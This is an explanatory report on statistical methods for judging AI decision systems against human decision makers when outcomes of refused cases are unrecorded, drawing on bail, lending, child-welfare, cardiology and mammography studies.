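The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had chosen its extra detentions by the algorithm's risk ranking, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only 33.2% did. The algorithm ranked the rest as safer, but the judges jailed them while releasing defendants it ranked as riskier.

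The judges could still have been right about those people and the algorithm wrong. Contraction tests this by counting outcomes. The next table starts from the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and shows how far failures to appear fall as more of those defendants are jailed. The random column assumes failures fall in proportion to the number of people released.

| Fifth of judges | Extra defendants jailed | Fewer failures: random | Fewer failures: judges | Fewer failures: algorithm | Extra jailing the algorithm needs to match the judges |
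|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6.6 points | 8.0% | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Third | 9.6 points | 11.6% | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 points |
| Fourth | 13.5 points | 16.3% | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 points |
| Strictest | 22.3 points | 26.9% | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 points |

The judges' extra detentions did only slightly better than jailing people at random. The algorithm's extra detentions prevented about twice as many failures as the judges' in the second row and about 60% more in the last. Averaged over the four groups, the algorithm needed 48.2% as many extra detentions as the judges to prevent the same number of failures, or could prevent 75.8% more failures with the same number of extra detentions.

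These are the study's strongest results because they use only recorded outcomes. But they concern the extra people whom strict judges jail, and the 17.1% of defendants whom the most lenient judges detained stay detained in every row.

### Did the judges know something the data didn't?

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the lenient judges were better at using unrecorded information. If they were, the people they released should have missed court less often than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. The researchers trained a new algorithm only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used it to predict outcomes for those released by the other judges. If the lenient judges had used unrecorded information better, these predictions would have been too low, but they matched the actual rates of failure to appear across the range of risk.

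The match also suggests that the strict judges did not choose their extra detentions by picking up real warning signs in court. If they had, the people they still released would have been safer than predicted. The check cannot rule out that all judges were equally good at spotting a few dangerous people who look harmless on paper. Every judge would have jailed those people, so they would not have affected the comparison.

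As a second check, Kleinberg and colleagues compared periods when the same judge released more or fewer defendants. They expected that if judges were using unrecorded information well, the failure rate among similar defendants would be lower when the judge released more. The opposite seems at least as likely, since a judge who releases more people has to include some they consider riskier. The estimated slope was small, at 0.012 with a standard error of 0.012. At the top of the 95% interval, raising the release rate by 10 percentage points would raise the failure rate among similar released defendants by about 0.4 points.

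Kleinberg and colleagues also used contraction with a different ranking. They trained a model to predict judges' decisions, without using any outcome data, and then simulated jailing people in order of how likely judges were to jail them. This "predicted judge" reflects judges' usual decisions but uses no information from the courtroom. If what judges noticed in court was useful, the real judges should have reduced failures more than the model did. When the jailing rate rose by 6.6 percentage points, the real judges reduced failures by 9.9% and the predicted judge reduced them by 13.4%.

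Part of the gain could come from averaging the views of many judges, so the researchers also built separate models of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. Departing from their usual pattern, whether because of mood or a defendant's manner, appears to have made judges' decisions worse on average. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, similarly treats irrelevant signals as one source of judges' errors, alongside mistakes in turning information into a forecast.

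But judges sometimes depart from a pattern because of real facts that are missing from the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that a few simple conditions could describe much of what judges in Harris County, Texas, did, leaving between 2% and 33% of cases unexplained, depending on the judge. When the researchers read the hearing records and forms for a sample of the unexplained cases, every one involved a clerical error, charges outside the county that the dataset lacked, or a detail that the judge had mentioned and nobody had coded. The study does not establish that those facts predicted anything, and the New York results suggest that judges there gave such facts too much weight. An evaluator with a few days to spare should still read some of the files where the human and the AI disagree. A missing column may explain half of them, and the firm could then give the AI that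 column.

### Letting the algorithm rank everyone

Contraction can only make a lenient decision maker stricter. Kleinberg and colleagues compared it to a car that warns the driver before a mistake, with the warning given when a judge is about to release a very risky defendant. They simulated such warnings for all judges, assuming the judges always obeyed, and found that raising the jailing rate by 1 percentage point would cut failures to appear by nearly 5%. Raising it by 6.7 points would cut them by 23.4%.

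A more radical policy, which they called re-ranking, would set aside the judges' decisions and jail people purely in order of predicted risk. It produced the study's best-known figures:

| | Defendants jailed | Failures to appear, as a share of all defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 26.4% | 11.3% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 26.4% | 8.5% (24.7% lower) |
| Algorithm, allowing as many failures | 15.3% (about 42% lower) | 11.3% |

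These figures rest on weaker evidence than the contraction results, because re-ranking releases people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each of these people the failure rate of released defendants with similar records. That rate is too low if the judges jailed them for good reasons that are not recorded in the data.

Most of the improvement does not depend on the guesses. If the jail population stays constant, re-ranking is a series of swaps, each of which jails a risky person whom the judge released and releases a safer person whom the judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues measured the two halves of each swap separately and found that most of the gain came from the jailing half, where the outcomes are on record because the judge released those people. The second policy in the table, which cuts the jail population by two-fifths, depends much more on the releasing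 half.

### The worst case

To test how badly the guesses could mislead, Kleinberg and colleagues let some jailed defendants be riskier than their records suggested, and used the lenient judges' decisions to set how many. Suppose the algorithm would release 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 10%, and the most lenient judges would release 90 of them. The 10% is credible for those 90, because lenient judges released similar people and the predictions proved accurate, so they contribute 9 failures. Even the lenient judges would have jailed the other 10, perhaps for a good reason. The study multiplied the risk of these 10 by a factor α, up to a maximum of 100%. They add 1 failure if α is 1, and 2 if α is 2. In the worst case all 10 fail, making 19 failures in total instead of 10.

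The factor works like the cap on refused loan applicants, except that it applies only to defendants whom even the most lenient judges would jail. The worst case is therefore much less severe than assuming that every jailed defendant would have failed if released. Limiting the factor to this group depends on cases being assigned to judges nearly at random.

| α | Fewer failures, same number jailed | Fewer jailed, same number of failures |
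|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| No limit (all would fail) | 14.4% | 18.5% |

On these figures, the algorithm keeps 58.3% of its reduction in failures and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, even if every defendant in the doubtful group would have failed to appear. However, the working paper also prints the rates behind the bottom row, and they imply smaller gains. The failure rate falls from the judges' 11.34% to 10.49%, a reduction of 7.5%, and the jailing rate falls from 26.4% to 23.43%, a reduction of about 11%. If the rates are right and the percentages wrong, the algorithm would keep only about 30% of its reduction in failures and 27% of its reduction in jailing. It would still do better than the judges, but anyone who quotes the 58.3% and 44.2% should mention the discrepancy.

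### Other ways the judges might have been right

The judges may have cared about more than court attendance, whatever the law required, so Kleinberg and colleagues also counted other outcomes. Re-ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear, while jailing the same number, also lowered re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for violent crimes by 15.0%. The share of jailed defendants who were black or Hispanic rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%. When the researchers made the algorithm jail exactly as many black and Hispanic defendants as the judges had, failures to appear still fell by 24.6%, almost the same as without that constraint. The data had no information on jobs or families, so these checks don't cover everything the judges may have cared about.

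The algorithm beat each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, so the result did not come from a few bad judges. It also held over time, since an algorithm trained on cases from 2008 to 2012 did as well on cases from early 2013.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tried the method on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. Re-ranking reduced failures by 18.8% with the same number of people released, or jailing by 24.5% with the same number of failures. But the records didn't identify the judges, so contraction was impossible. The national figures therefore depend on filled-in outcomes and lack the check against lenient judges that supports the New York results.

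### Testing one judge at a time

The contraction results pool many judges, so they don't show which judges were making mistakes. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) tested individual New York bail judges, checking whether any combination of preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions sensible.

Without further assumptions, a judge's private information or preferences could explain any pattern of decisions. A judge who jails first-time defendants and releases people who have missed court ten times might have known something about each of them, or might value the freedom of the second group more. Rambachan proves that the data can never rule out such explanations if every recorded feature may affect what the judge wants, or if the missing outcomes could take any value. The test therefore requires the evaluator to name some features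 that matter to the judge only as signs of risk, and to use the near-random assignment of cases to put bounds on how jailed defendants would have behaved.

Suppose a defendant's race may affect a judge's preferences, but earlier missed court dates matter only because they predict new ones. Among defendants of the same race, a judge who sees the risks correctly has some limit, say 40%, and releases those below it and jails those above it. Private information changes which people fall on each side. It can't change the fact that every group of released people must fail at a rate of 40% or less, and every group of jailed people would have failed at 40% or more. So for any two groups, v and v′, that differ only in their earlier missed dates:

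P(Y = 1 | D = 1, v) ≤ highest possible P(Y = 1 | D = 0, v′)

If a released group fails more often than a jailed group possibly could have, the judge has ranked them wrongly, wherever the limit lies.

The bound on the right comes from more lenient colleagues. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 5 of them fail to appear. A lenient colleague releases 95 of a similar 100, and 9 fail. Releasing all 100 would have led to between 9 and 14 failures, because the colleague's other 5 defendants add at most 5. Subtracting the stricter judge's 5 failures leaves between 4 and 9 among the 20 defendants that judge jailed, a rate of 20% to 45%. If the same judge releases people with long histories of missed dates and half of them fail to appear, no single limit on risk can justify both decisions. The judge could have released some of the jailed defendants with clean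 records, jailed the same number from the second group, and had fewer failures.

Rambachan found mistakes of this kind in the decisions of at least 20% of New York's judges between 2008 and 2013. The share could be higher, because other judges may have made errors too small for the bounds to expose. The mistakes arose mainly with defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, because judges reacted too little to the difference between very low and very high risk. That fits Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants.

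The two studies test judges against different standards. According to Rambachan, the earlier comparison supports conclusions about judges' errors only if all judges have the same private information and the same preferences, and those preferences don't vary with the defendant. The newer test allows all of these to vary, but it still depends on which features the evaluator assumes matter only as signs of risk. If the evaluator assumes this about age, but judges are more lenient with older defendants out of sympathy, that leniency will look like an error. Rambachan therefore tried several versions of the assumption.

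Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who had failed the test with an algorithm. He scored the results by a weighted average of failures to appear and people jailed, and filled in missing outcomes with the least favourable values the bounds allowed. Automating only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where the mistakes were, never did worse than the judges and improved the score by up to 20%. Automating all of these judges' decisions improved the score at some weights and worsened it by up to 25% at others.

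## Estimating outcomes for cases that no human accepted

Contraction can't score an AI on cases that even the most lenient reviewer refused. The two-reviewer example had 100 such cases, and without further assumptions, anywhere from 0 to 100 of them might have failed if accepted. The methods below narrow that range by adding assumptions. Some use only the existing records, and others add outside facts or experts' opinions.

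### Filling in from similar accepted cases

Imputation replaces each missing outcome with an estimate. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the completed outcome as

Ỹ = D × Y + (1 − D) × Ŷ

Accepted cases keep their recorded outcome. Each refused case gets a predicted outcome, Ŷ, drawn at random with the estimated risk as the probability of failure. Rounding to the more likely outcome would be a mistake, because 100 people with a 14% risk would count as no failures rather than about 14.

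Suppose the lenient reviewer's files come in two kinds.

| File | Applicants | Accepted | Failed | Refused | Estimated failures among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 640 | 600 | 30 (5%) | 40 | 2 |
| Weak | 360 | 300 | 60 (20%) | 60 | 12 |

If refused applicants fail as often as accepted ones with the same kind of file, 14 of the 100 refused applicants would have failed, making 104 failures in all. Weighting the accepted applicants gives the same total. The reviewer accepted 300 of the 360 weak files, so each accepted one stands for 1.2 applicants and the 60 failures count as 72. The strong files contribute the other 32.

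With dozens of features instead of two kinds of file, the evaluator needs one statistical model for the risk and another for the chance of acceptance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines the two in a "doubly robust" estimator, which gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. For an AI's failure rate, the usual version is the average over all cases of

T × [m(X) + D × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)]

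where T is the AI's decision, m(X) the predicted risk and e(X) the predicted chance that the human accepts. Suppose the risk model wrongly gives weak files a risk of 15%. It predicts 54 failures among all 360, but only 45 among the 300 accepted, where there were really 60. The 15 it missed count as 18 after weighting, which brings the total back to 72.

As with matching, unrecorded information and a lack of overlap can both make the estimate wrong, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives exact figures only by assuming that neither is a problem. When reviewers accept very few cases of a given kind, each accepted case gets a very large weight. If a reviewer accepted 2 of 200 similar applicants, each of the two represents 100 people, and a single default adds 100 defaults to the estimate.

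A rota makes it possible to test for unrecorded information. The evaluator builds the risk model from the strict reviewer's accepted cases and uses it to predict failures among the lenient reviewer's. If it predicts 76 and there were 90, the strict reviewer was probably refusing people for good reasons that are missing from the files, and the lenient reviewer may have done the same. (With 1,000 cases each, a gap of 14 could be chance. With 10,000 each, a gap of 140 would be hard to explain that way.)

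### Extending the trend in leniency

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If a fair rota assigned this judge's cases, the failure rate among the people released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers plot the failure rate among the defendants each real judge released against that judge's release rate, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

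The next table adds two stricter reviewers to the running example and fits a straight line and a curve (a quadratic) to all four.

| Acceptance rate | Failures per accepted case | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 70% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 100% | unknown | 11.4% | 12.4% |

The straight line implies 114 failures per 1,000 applicants and the curve implies 124. Since 90 of those failures are already on record, 24 or 34 of the 100 refused people would have failed. The line misses each point by only 0.2 percentage points, and chance alone moves these rates by about 1 point when each reviewer has 1,000 cases, so we can't tell from the data which fit is right. The line's 24% failure rate for refused people seems too low, though, which is some reason to prefer the curve. Marginal cases between the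 two most lenient reviewers failed 26% of the time, and the people whom even the most lenient reviewer refused should be riskier than that.

The method requires near-random assignment, reviewers who affect outcomes only through their decisions, and a trend that continues past the most lenient reviewer. Reviewers don't have to rank cases in the same order. Evaluators can check only indirectly whether the trend continues, by leaving out the most lenient reviewer and predicting that person's rate from the others. Here the straight line would predict 9.3% and the curve 10.0%.

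Passing this check does not protect against cases that every reviewer refuses. If 20 of the 100 applicants had forged documents that any reviewer would spot, no reviewer would accept those applicants, so no trend in the accepted cases could reveal them.

The shape of the trend matters less when the extension is short. In New York, judges released 72% of defendants on average, but some released 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues used the method to correct a risk model for the missing outcomes, which cut its mean squared error by about 12.5%. However, they calculated the error from the extrapolated figures, so the improvement isn't an independent check on the method. Their main results were similar when they extended the trend in other ways. An earlier paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), used the approach to assess algorithms. It found that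 a machine-learning algorithm and a simpler regression both discriminated against Black defendants, although the training data left out race.

An evaluator can extrapolate less by looking only at cases the AI would accept. In the earlier example, the AI would accept 850 of each reviewer's cases. The strict reviewer accepted 88.2% of those, with 46 failures, and the lenient reviewer accepted 96.5%, with 60 failures. A straight line through these two results has to be extended only 3.5 percentage points to reach 100% acceptance. It gives about 67 failures for the AI, which is within the bounds of 60 to 90.

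### When several reviewers pin down the error

Chen and colleagues ask when records from several decision makers are enough to calculate an AI's error exactly. They start from the ratio behind the marginal failure rate, in a form that works for any number of reviewers:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(R, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

Here Z identifies the reviewer, R is the recorded failure, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. If the formula holds for every kind of case, the evaluator knows the risk of each kind and can work out how often the AI would be wrong. Given near-random assignment, they prove that it holds if and only if

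Cov(Cov(D, Z | X, U), P(Y = 1 | X, U) | X) = 0

Among cases with the same recorded features, the unrecorded information that affects how much the choice of reviewer matters must be unrelated to the information that affects the risk.

They give three situations in which this is true. The recorded features may contain everything relevant to the outcome. The unrecorded facts that sway reviewers may be independent of those that affect outcomes. Or all reviewers may respond to unrecorded facts to the same degree. To illustrate the last, suppose half of the applicants seem evasive and default 20% of the time, while the others default 5% of the time, so the average default rate is 12.5%.

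| | Accepts, not evasive | Accepts, evasive | All accepted | Failures, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 70% | 50% | 60% | 6.75% |
| Lenient officer, same reaction | 90% | 70% | 80% | 9.25% |
| Lenient officer, ignores manner | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10.00% |

Evasiveness lowers an applicant's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points with the strict officer. If it has the same effect with the lenient officer, the ratio is 2.5 / 20, or 12.5%, which is correct. If the lenient officer ignores evasiveness, the ratio is 3.25 / 20, or about 16%. No one could tell from the records that the second answer is wrong.

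When the condition fails, the data can only bound the failure rate. For each kind of case, the lower bound is the highest share of recorded failures for any reviewer, and the upper bound is the lowest combined share of failures and refusals for any reviewer. With officers who react alike, the default rate must lie between 9.25% and 29.25%. Chen and colleagues prove that any value between these bounds fits the data, so narrowing them requires another assumption. The bounds also partly test the exact formula, because a ratio outside them shows that its condition is false.

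The bounds may work better than the exact formula even where the formula's condition holds. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 real home loans, simulated the decisions of ten loan officers, and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers would have refused. Models trained with the bounds predicted repayment better than models trained with the exact formula, even in simulations that satisfied the formula's condition. Their tentative explanation is that the formula's ratio is hard to estimate, since it divides one uncertain quantity by another.

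### Modelling why the reviewer refused

If an officer refuses an applicant with an excellent file, the applicant probably interviewed badly, but a refusal reveals little when the file is poor. Suppose 5% of applicants interview badly, whatever their files look like.

| File | Accepted after a good interview | Accepted after a bad one | Share of refused applicants who interviewed badly |
|---|---|---|---|
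| Excellent | 98% | 20% | 68% |
| Poor | 30% | 5% | 7% |

If excellent applicants default 4% of the time after a good interview and 40% after a bad one, those the officer refused would have defaulted about 28% of the time. Imputing their default rate from accepted applicants would give 4.4%.

An evaluator has to infer these interview figures. *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labeled Data* does this with two linked equations, one for the decision and one for the outcome. Both include the recorded features and a hidden risk factor, and each judge has a separate level of leniency. A program finds many sets of values that fit the records, uses each set to fill in the missing outcomes, and averages the resulting failure rates.

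The paper tests this on 7,000 artificial cases shared among 14 judges, who accept between 10% and 70% of their cases. On these data, contraction can't estimate outcomes at acceptance rates above 70%, and it uses only one judge's cases, about 250 after half of the data go to training. The model uses every judge's cases and can give an estimate at any acceptance rate. Mathioudakis reports that its results were more accurate and less variable than those of earlier methods. But the test favored the model, because the artificial outcomes followed the kind of equation it assumes.

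With real data, the form of the equations is a guess, and so is the assumption that reviewers respond sensibly to what they see. If an officer refuses people with excellent files out of prejudice, the model will wrongly attribute those refusals to hidden risk. A useful check is to hide the most lenient reviewer's outcomes, fit the model to the rest, and see whether it predicts the hidden outcomes.

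### Using a known total

Sometimes another source gives the overall failure rate. In the loan officer example, there were 40 known defaults, and the AI avoided 19 of them but approved 100 people the officer had refused. Suppose a credit bureau's figures show that 5.5% of such applicants default. Then 55 of the 1,000 applicants would default, including 15 whom the officer refused. Even if the AI approved all 15, it would have at most 36 defaults, fewer than the officer's 40. If the rate were 7%, 30 of the refused applicants would default, and the AI could have as many as 51 defaults, so we couldn't tell whether it had fewer than the officer.

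Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, build the known overall rate of disease into a model of breast cancer risk. They used records of 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger, 51% of whom had a mammogram over the next ten years. About 3% of the women tested received a diagnosis, or roughly 1.5% of the whole group. Published statistics put the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women.

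A total gives only the average risk of untested women, so the model needs another assumption to estimate how risk differs between them. The researchers assumed that some features, such as height, affect a woman's chance of a test only through her risk of cancer. They did not assume this for age, ethnicity, deprivation and genetic risk, which could affect testing in other ways.

Without the 2% figure, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence. Britain invites women for screening from the age of 50, so those who have a mammogram earlier tend to be at unusually high risk, and the model treated them as typical of their age. Including the figure removed the false decline. Balachandar and colleagues also checked the model on untested women who came back for a later visit. Among the fifth with the highest estimated risk, 4.1% had developed cancer,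 compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. This is encouraging, though women who return may differ from those who don't.

The total has to cover the same population and period as the records and use the same definition of failure. When most failures are already known, a small error in the total causes a large error in the estimate. If the right figure for these women were 1.8% instead of 2%, the estimated rate among the untested would fall by almost half.

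### Treating consistent refusals as answers

When every expert would refuse a case, they may be right. De-Arteaga and colleagues based a procedure on this idea in 2018. They train a model to predict the human decision, find cases with less than a 5% chance of acceptance, and record the experts' implied prediction as the outcome. For example, a loan that every officer would refuse counts as a default. The remaining cases keep their recorded outcomes, and the evaluator can weight them as in ordinary imputation. The procedure supplies outcomes for cases like New Hampshire's murder arrests.

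The researchers tested the procedure on 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child went into care within two years. The procedure hardly changed the model's overall performance, because there were few reports that workers would almost certainly have dismissed. It helped much more when they replaced the real labels with artificial ones in which consistent dismissals were common and always correct.

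Consistency between workers is harder to measure when only one person handles each case. If the same worker covers every night shift, a model may predict night-time decisions confidently only because it has learned that worker's habits. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one worker's cases counted slightly more. They discard cases where the prediction depends on one or very few workers.

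This procedure can't rule out a mistake that all the experts share. Suppose a bank's officers have always refused people who have no fixed address, although most would have repaid. The procedure would record all of them as defaults, and if an AI approved them, every approval would be marked as an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that observed data alone cannot show whether experts who agree are correct. The method may be reasonable for training an AI to respect experts' judgment, but it is circular as a way to decide whether the AI or the experts are right, because it settles the disputed cases in the experts' favour before the comparison begins. Evaluators should use it only for refusals with a reason that outsiders can verify, such as a forged passport.

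### Later events as a substitute: testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack, but untested patients remain in the records. A missed heart attack can lead to further heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death, and a hospital may learn of these events within weeks.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained an algorithm on tested patients to predict who was having a heart attack, then applied it to everyone. It rated some untested patients as high-risk, and many of them suffered serious heart problems or died after going home. These patients should have done well if the doctors, who had seen and spoken to them, had known better than the algorithm. Doctors had also tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and those tests brought little benefit.

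A bad outcome in an untested patient does not prove that a test would have helped, because the patient may have been too ill to treat. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared hospital shifts in which staff tested more patients with shifts in which they tested fewer. High-risk patients did better if they happened to arrive during a shift with more testing. That is much stronger evidence of a mistake than bad outcomes in untested patients alone.

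Turning later events into a number of missed heart attacks takes two more figures. Suppose 4% of untested high-risk patients have a serious event within 30 days. If 30% of missed heart attacks lead to such an event, and 1% of other patients have one anyway, the share p with a missed heart attack satisfies

0.30p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.04

so p is about 10%. If only 20% of missed heart attacks lead to an event, p is about 16%. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the AI ranks untested patients sensibly can skip this step, provided that later events are equally good evidence of a missed heart attack for all of them.

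*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, co-authored by Obermeyer, shows how badly an algorithm can fail this check. The researchers trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would then need a stent or bypass surgery. Among patients who had the test, their AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUC for serious events within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

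The explanation is that some heart conditions don't show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets an invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore often very ill, and a model trained on them learns that a normal ECG is a bad sign. In one of the paper's simulations, 70% of disease is invisible on the ECG and doctors choose carefully whom to test. Its formulas imply these risks:

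| | Healthiest-looking ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that predicted risk perfectly among tested patients would still rank these two groups of untested patients the wrong way round.

Later events are an imperfect substitute, since some missed heart attacks cause no event and some events have other causes. But these flaws alone are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also trained models on Chinese patients, using conditions that show on an ECG. These models reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 against the same kind of later event. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. Evaluators should therefore check an AI against later events among untested people before trusting its results among tested ones. A refund desk could do something similar by looking for refused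 customers who later won a dispute through their bank.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Some outcomes cannot be learned from later records. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody can learn whether the doctors were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, published in August 2026, covers 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had unknown outcomes because of this or a similar event. Between three and five experts read a summary of each of these 1,429 cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. Each expert chose one of seven probability ranges, and the researchers averaged the answers for each case.

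The study scores models separately on the two groups of patients because opinions and outcomes are different kinds of evidence. The Brier score in the next table is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25.

| Model's training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
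|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Some weight on experts' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models had similar AUCs, but the model trained on known outcomes predicted a far better chance of recovery for the other patients than the experts did. The model that agreed most with the experts did so partly because it predicted a poor outcome for nearly everyone, including patients who recovered.

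We can't tell from these figures whether the experts or the first model came closer to the truth about the 1,429 patients. The experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, and an AI that agreed with them would then repeat the error. An evaluator who commissions such estimates should mix in cases with known outcomes, without telling the experts which they are. If the experts estimate a 10% chance of recovery for a group in which 25% recovered, their other estimates are probably too low as well. Experts who do well on the known cases may still misjudge the rest, which are often harder.

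### Choosing a method

| What the evaluator has | Method | What must be true | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full files, and some accepted cases of every kind | Imputation | Reviewers used no relevant unrecorded information | Predict a lenient reviewer's failures from a strict one's cases | Refused people are riskier than their files suggest |
| A fair rota, with someone who accepts nearly everything | Extend the trend in leniency | The trend continues to full acceptance | Leave out the most lenient reviewer; compare a line and a curve | Cases that everyone refuses leave no trace |
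| A fair rota, with reviewers who react alike to unrecorded facts | Chen, Li and Mao's exact formula | Reactions to those facts do not differ in ways related to risk | The answer lies within the bounds | A believable but wrong figure |
| Several reviewers and a good idea of how they decide | Model the decision | The equations are roughly right | Predict a hidden reviewer's outcomes | Prejudice looks like hidden risk |
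| A reliable overall failure rate | Known total | It describes the same population and outcome | Try higher and lower totals; follow up some refused cases | A small error in the total greatly changes the answer |
| Refusals with a reason that outsiders can verify | Count refusals as bad outcomes | The experts are right | Audit the reasons; check that no single expert dominates | Shared mistakes become the standard |
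| Later records of refused people | Substitute outcome | Later events track the missing outcome | Compare the two where both are known | Events with other causes; failures that never surface |
| Only specialists' opinions | Expert annotation | Their estimates are accurate on average | Mix in cases with known outcomes | Experts share the original decision makers' bias |
| None of these | Worst-case bounds, or accepting a few refused cases at random | Only what the bounds or the random selection require | Check the records or the selection | The range is too wide to decide, or the trial is too risky to run |

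## Randomising cases between the AI, the human and the two together

All the methods so far use decisions that people have already made. An evaluator who can influence new cases has a stronger option, which is to assign each case at random to the AI, the human or the two together.

| What the draw decides | What it measures | What stays unknown | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI or a person handles the case | The difference in harm on the same case mix | Outcomes of the cases that each refuses | Some people get the worse decision maker |
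| Whether a person sees the AI's advice | The effect of the advice on human decisions | How the AI would do alone, except within bounds | People may carry what they learn into cases without advice |
| Whether a refused case goes ahead anyway | The failure rate among refusals | Outcomes of cases too dangerous to include | Failures that the refusal would have prevented |
| Whether the other party redoes a finished case | How each would do on the same task | Effects of decisions that nobody carried out | Expert time or computing |

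A firm that could use the AI, the human or the two together should randomise cases among all three. Many firms plan to have a person and an AI work together, but the pair can do worse than the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4, now a very old model, and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalyses six clinical settings and finds that doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, however, the pair did better than either alone.

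### Sending whole cases to the AI or to a person

Suppose the lender from the earlier example receives 2,000 applications, and a draw sends half to the loan officer and half to the AI.

| Who decides | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 800 | 40 | 760 | 200 |
| AI | 800 | 29 | 771 | 200 |

The evaluator can now compare defaults directly, without matching or caps. But randomising has not removed the selective labels. Each group still contains 200 refused applicants with no outcome, so nobody can count either party's wrongful refusals.

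The difference in wrongful refusals is easier to find. Because applicants were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The AI lent to 11 more of them, so it must have wrongly refused about 11 fewer. It also had 11 fewer defaults, which makes about 22 fewer errors in all. But the table doesn't show how many good applicants the officer turned away, which could be 20 or 190.

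As before, this assumes that a borrower repays or defaults regardless of who approved the loan.

Chance affects this comparison more than one in which the AI and the human judge the same applications. With 1,000 applications in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 27 fewer defaults with the AI to 5 more. Rarer harms require far larger trials.

### The Swedish mammography trial

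In breast screening, follow-up tests show whether a woman has cancer, but she gets them only if radiologists call her back. If they see nothing suspicious, a cancer they missed goes unrecorded until someone finds it later. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. The trial tested radiologists with AI, not AI alone. The next table combines the trial's results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer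 Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from Sánchez's review.

| | With AI | Two radiologists | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
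| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

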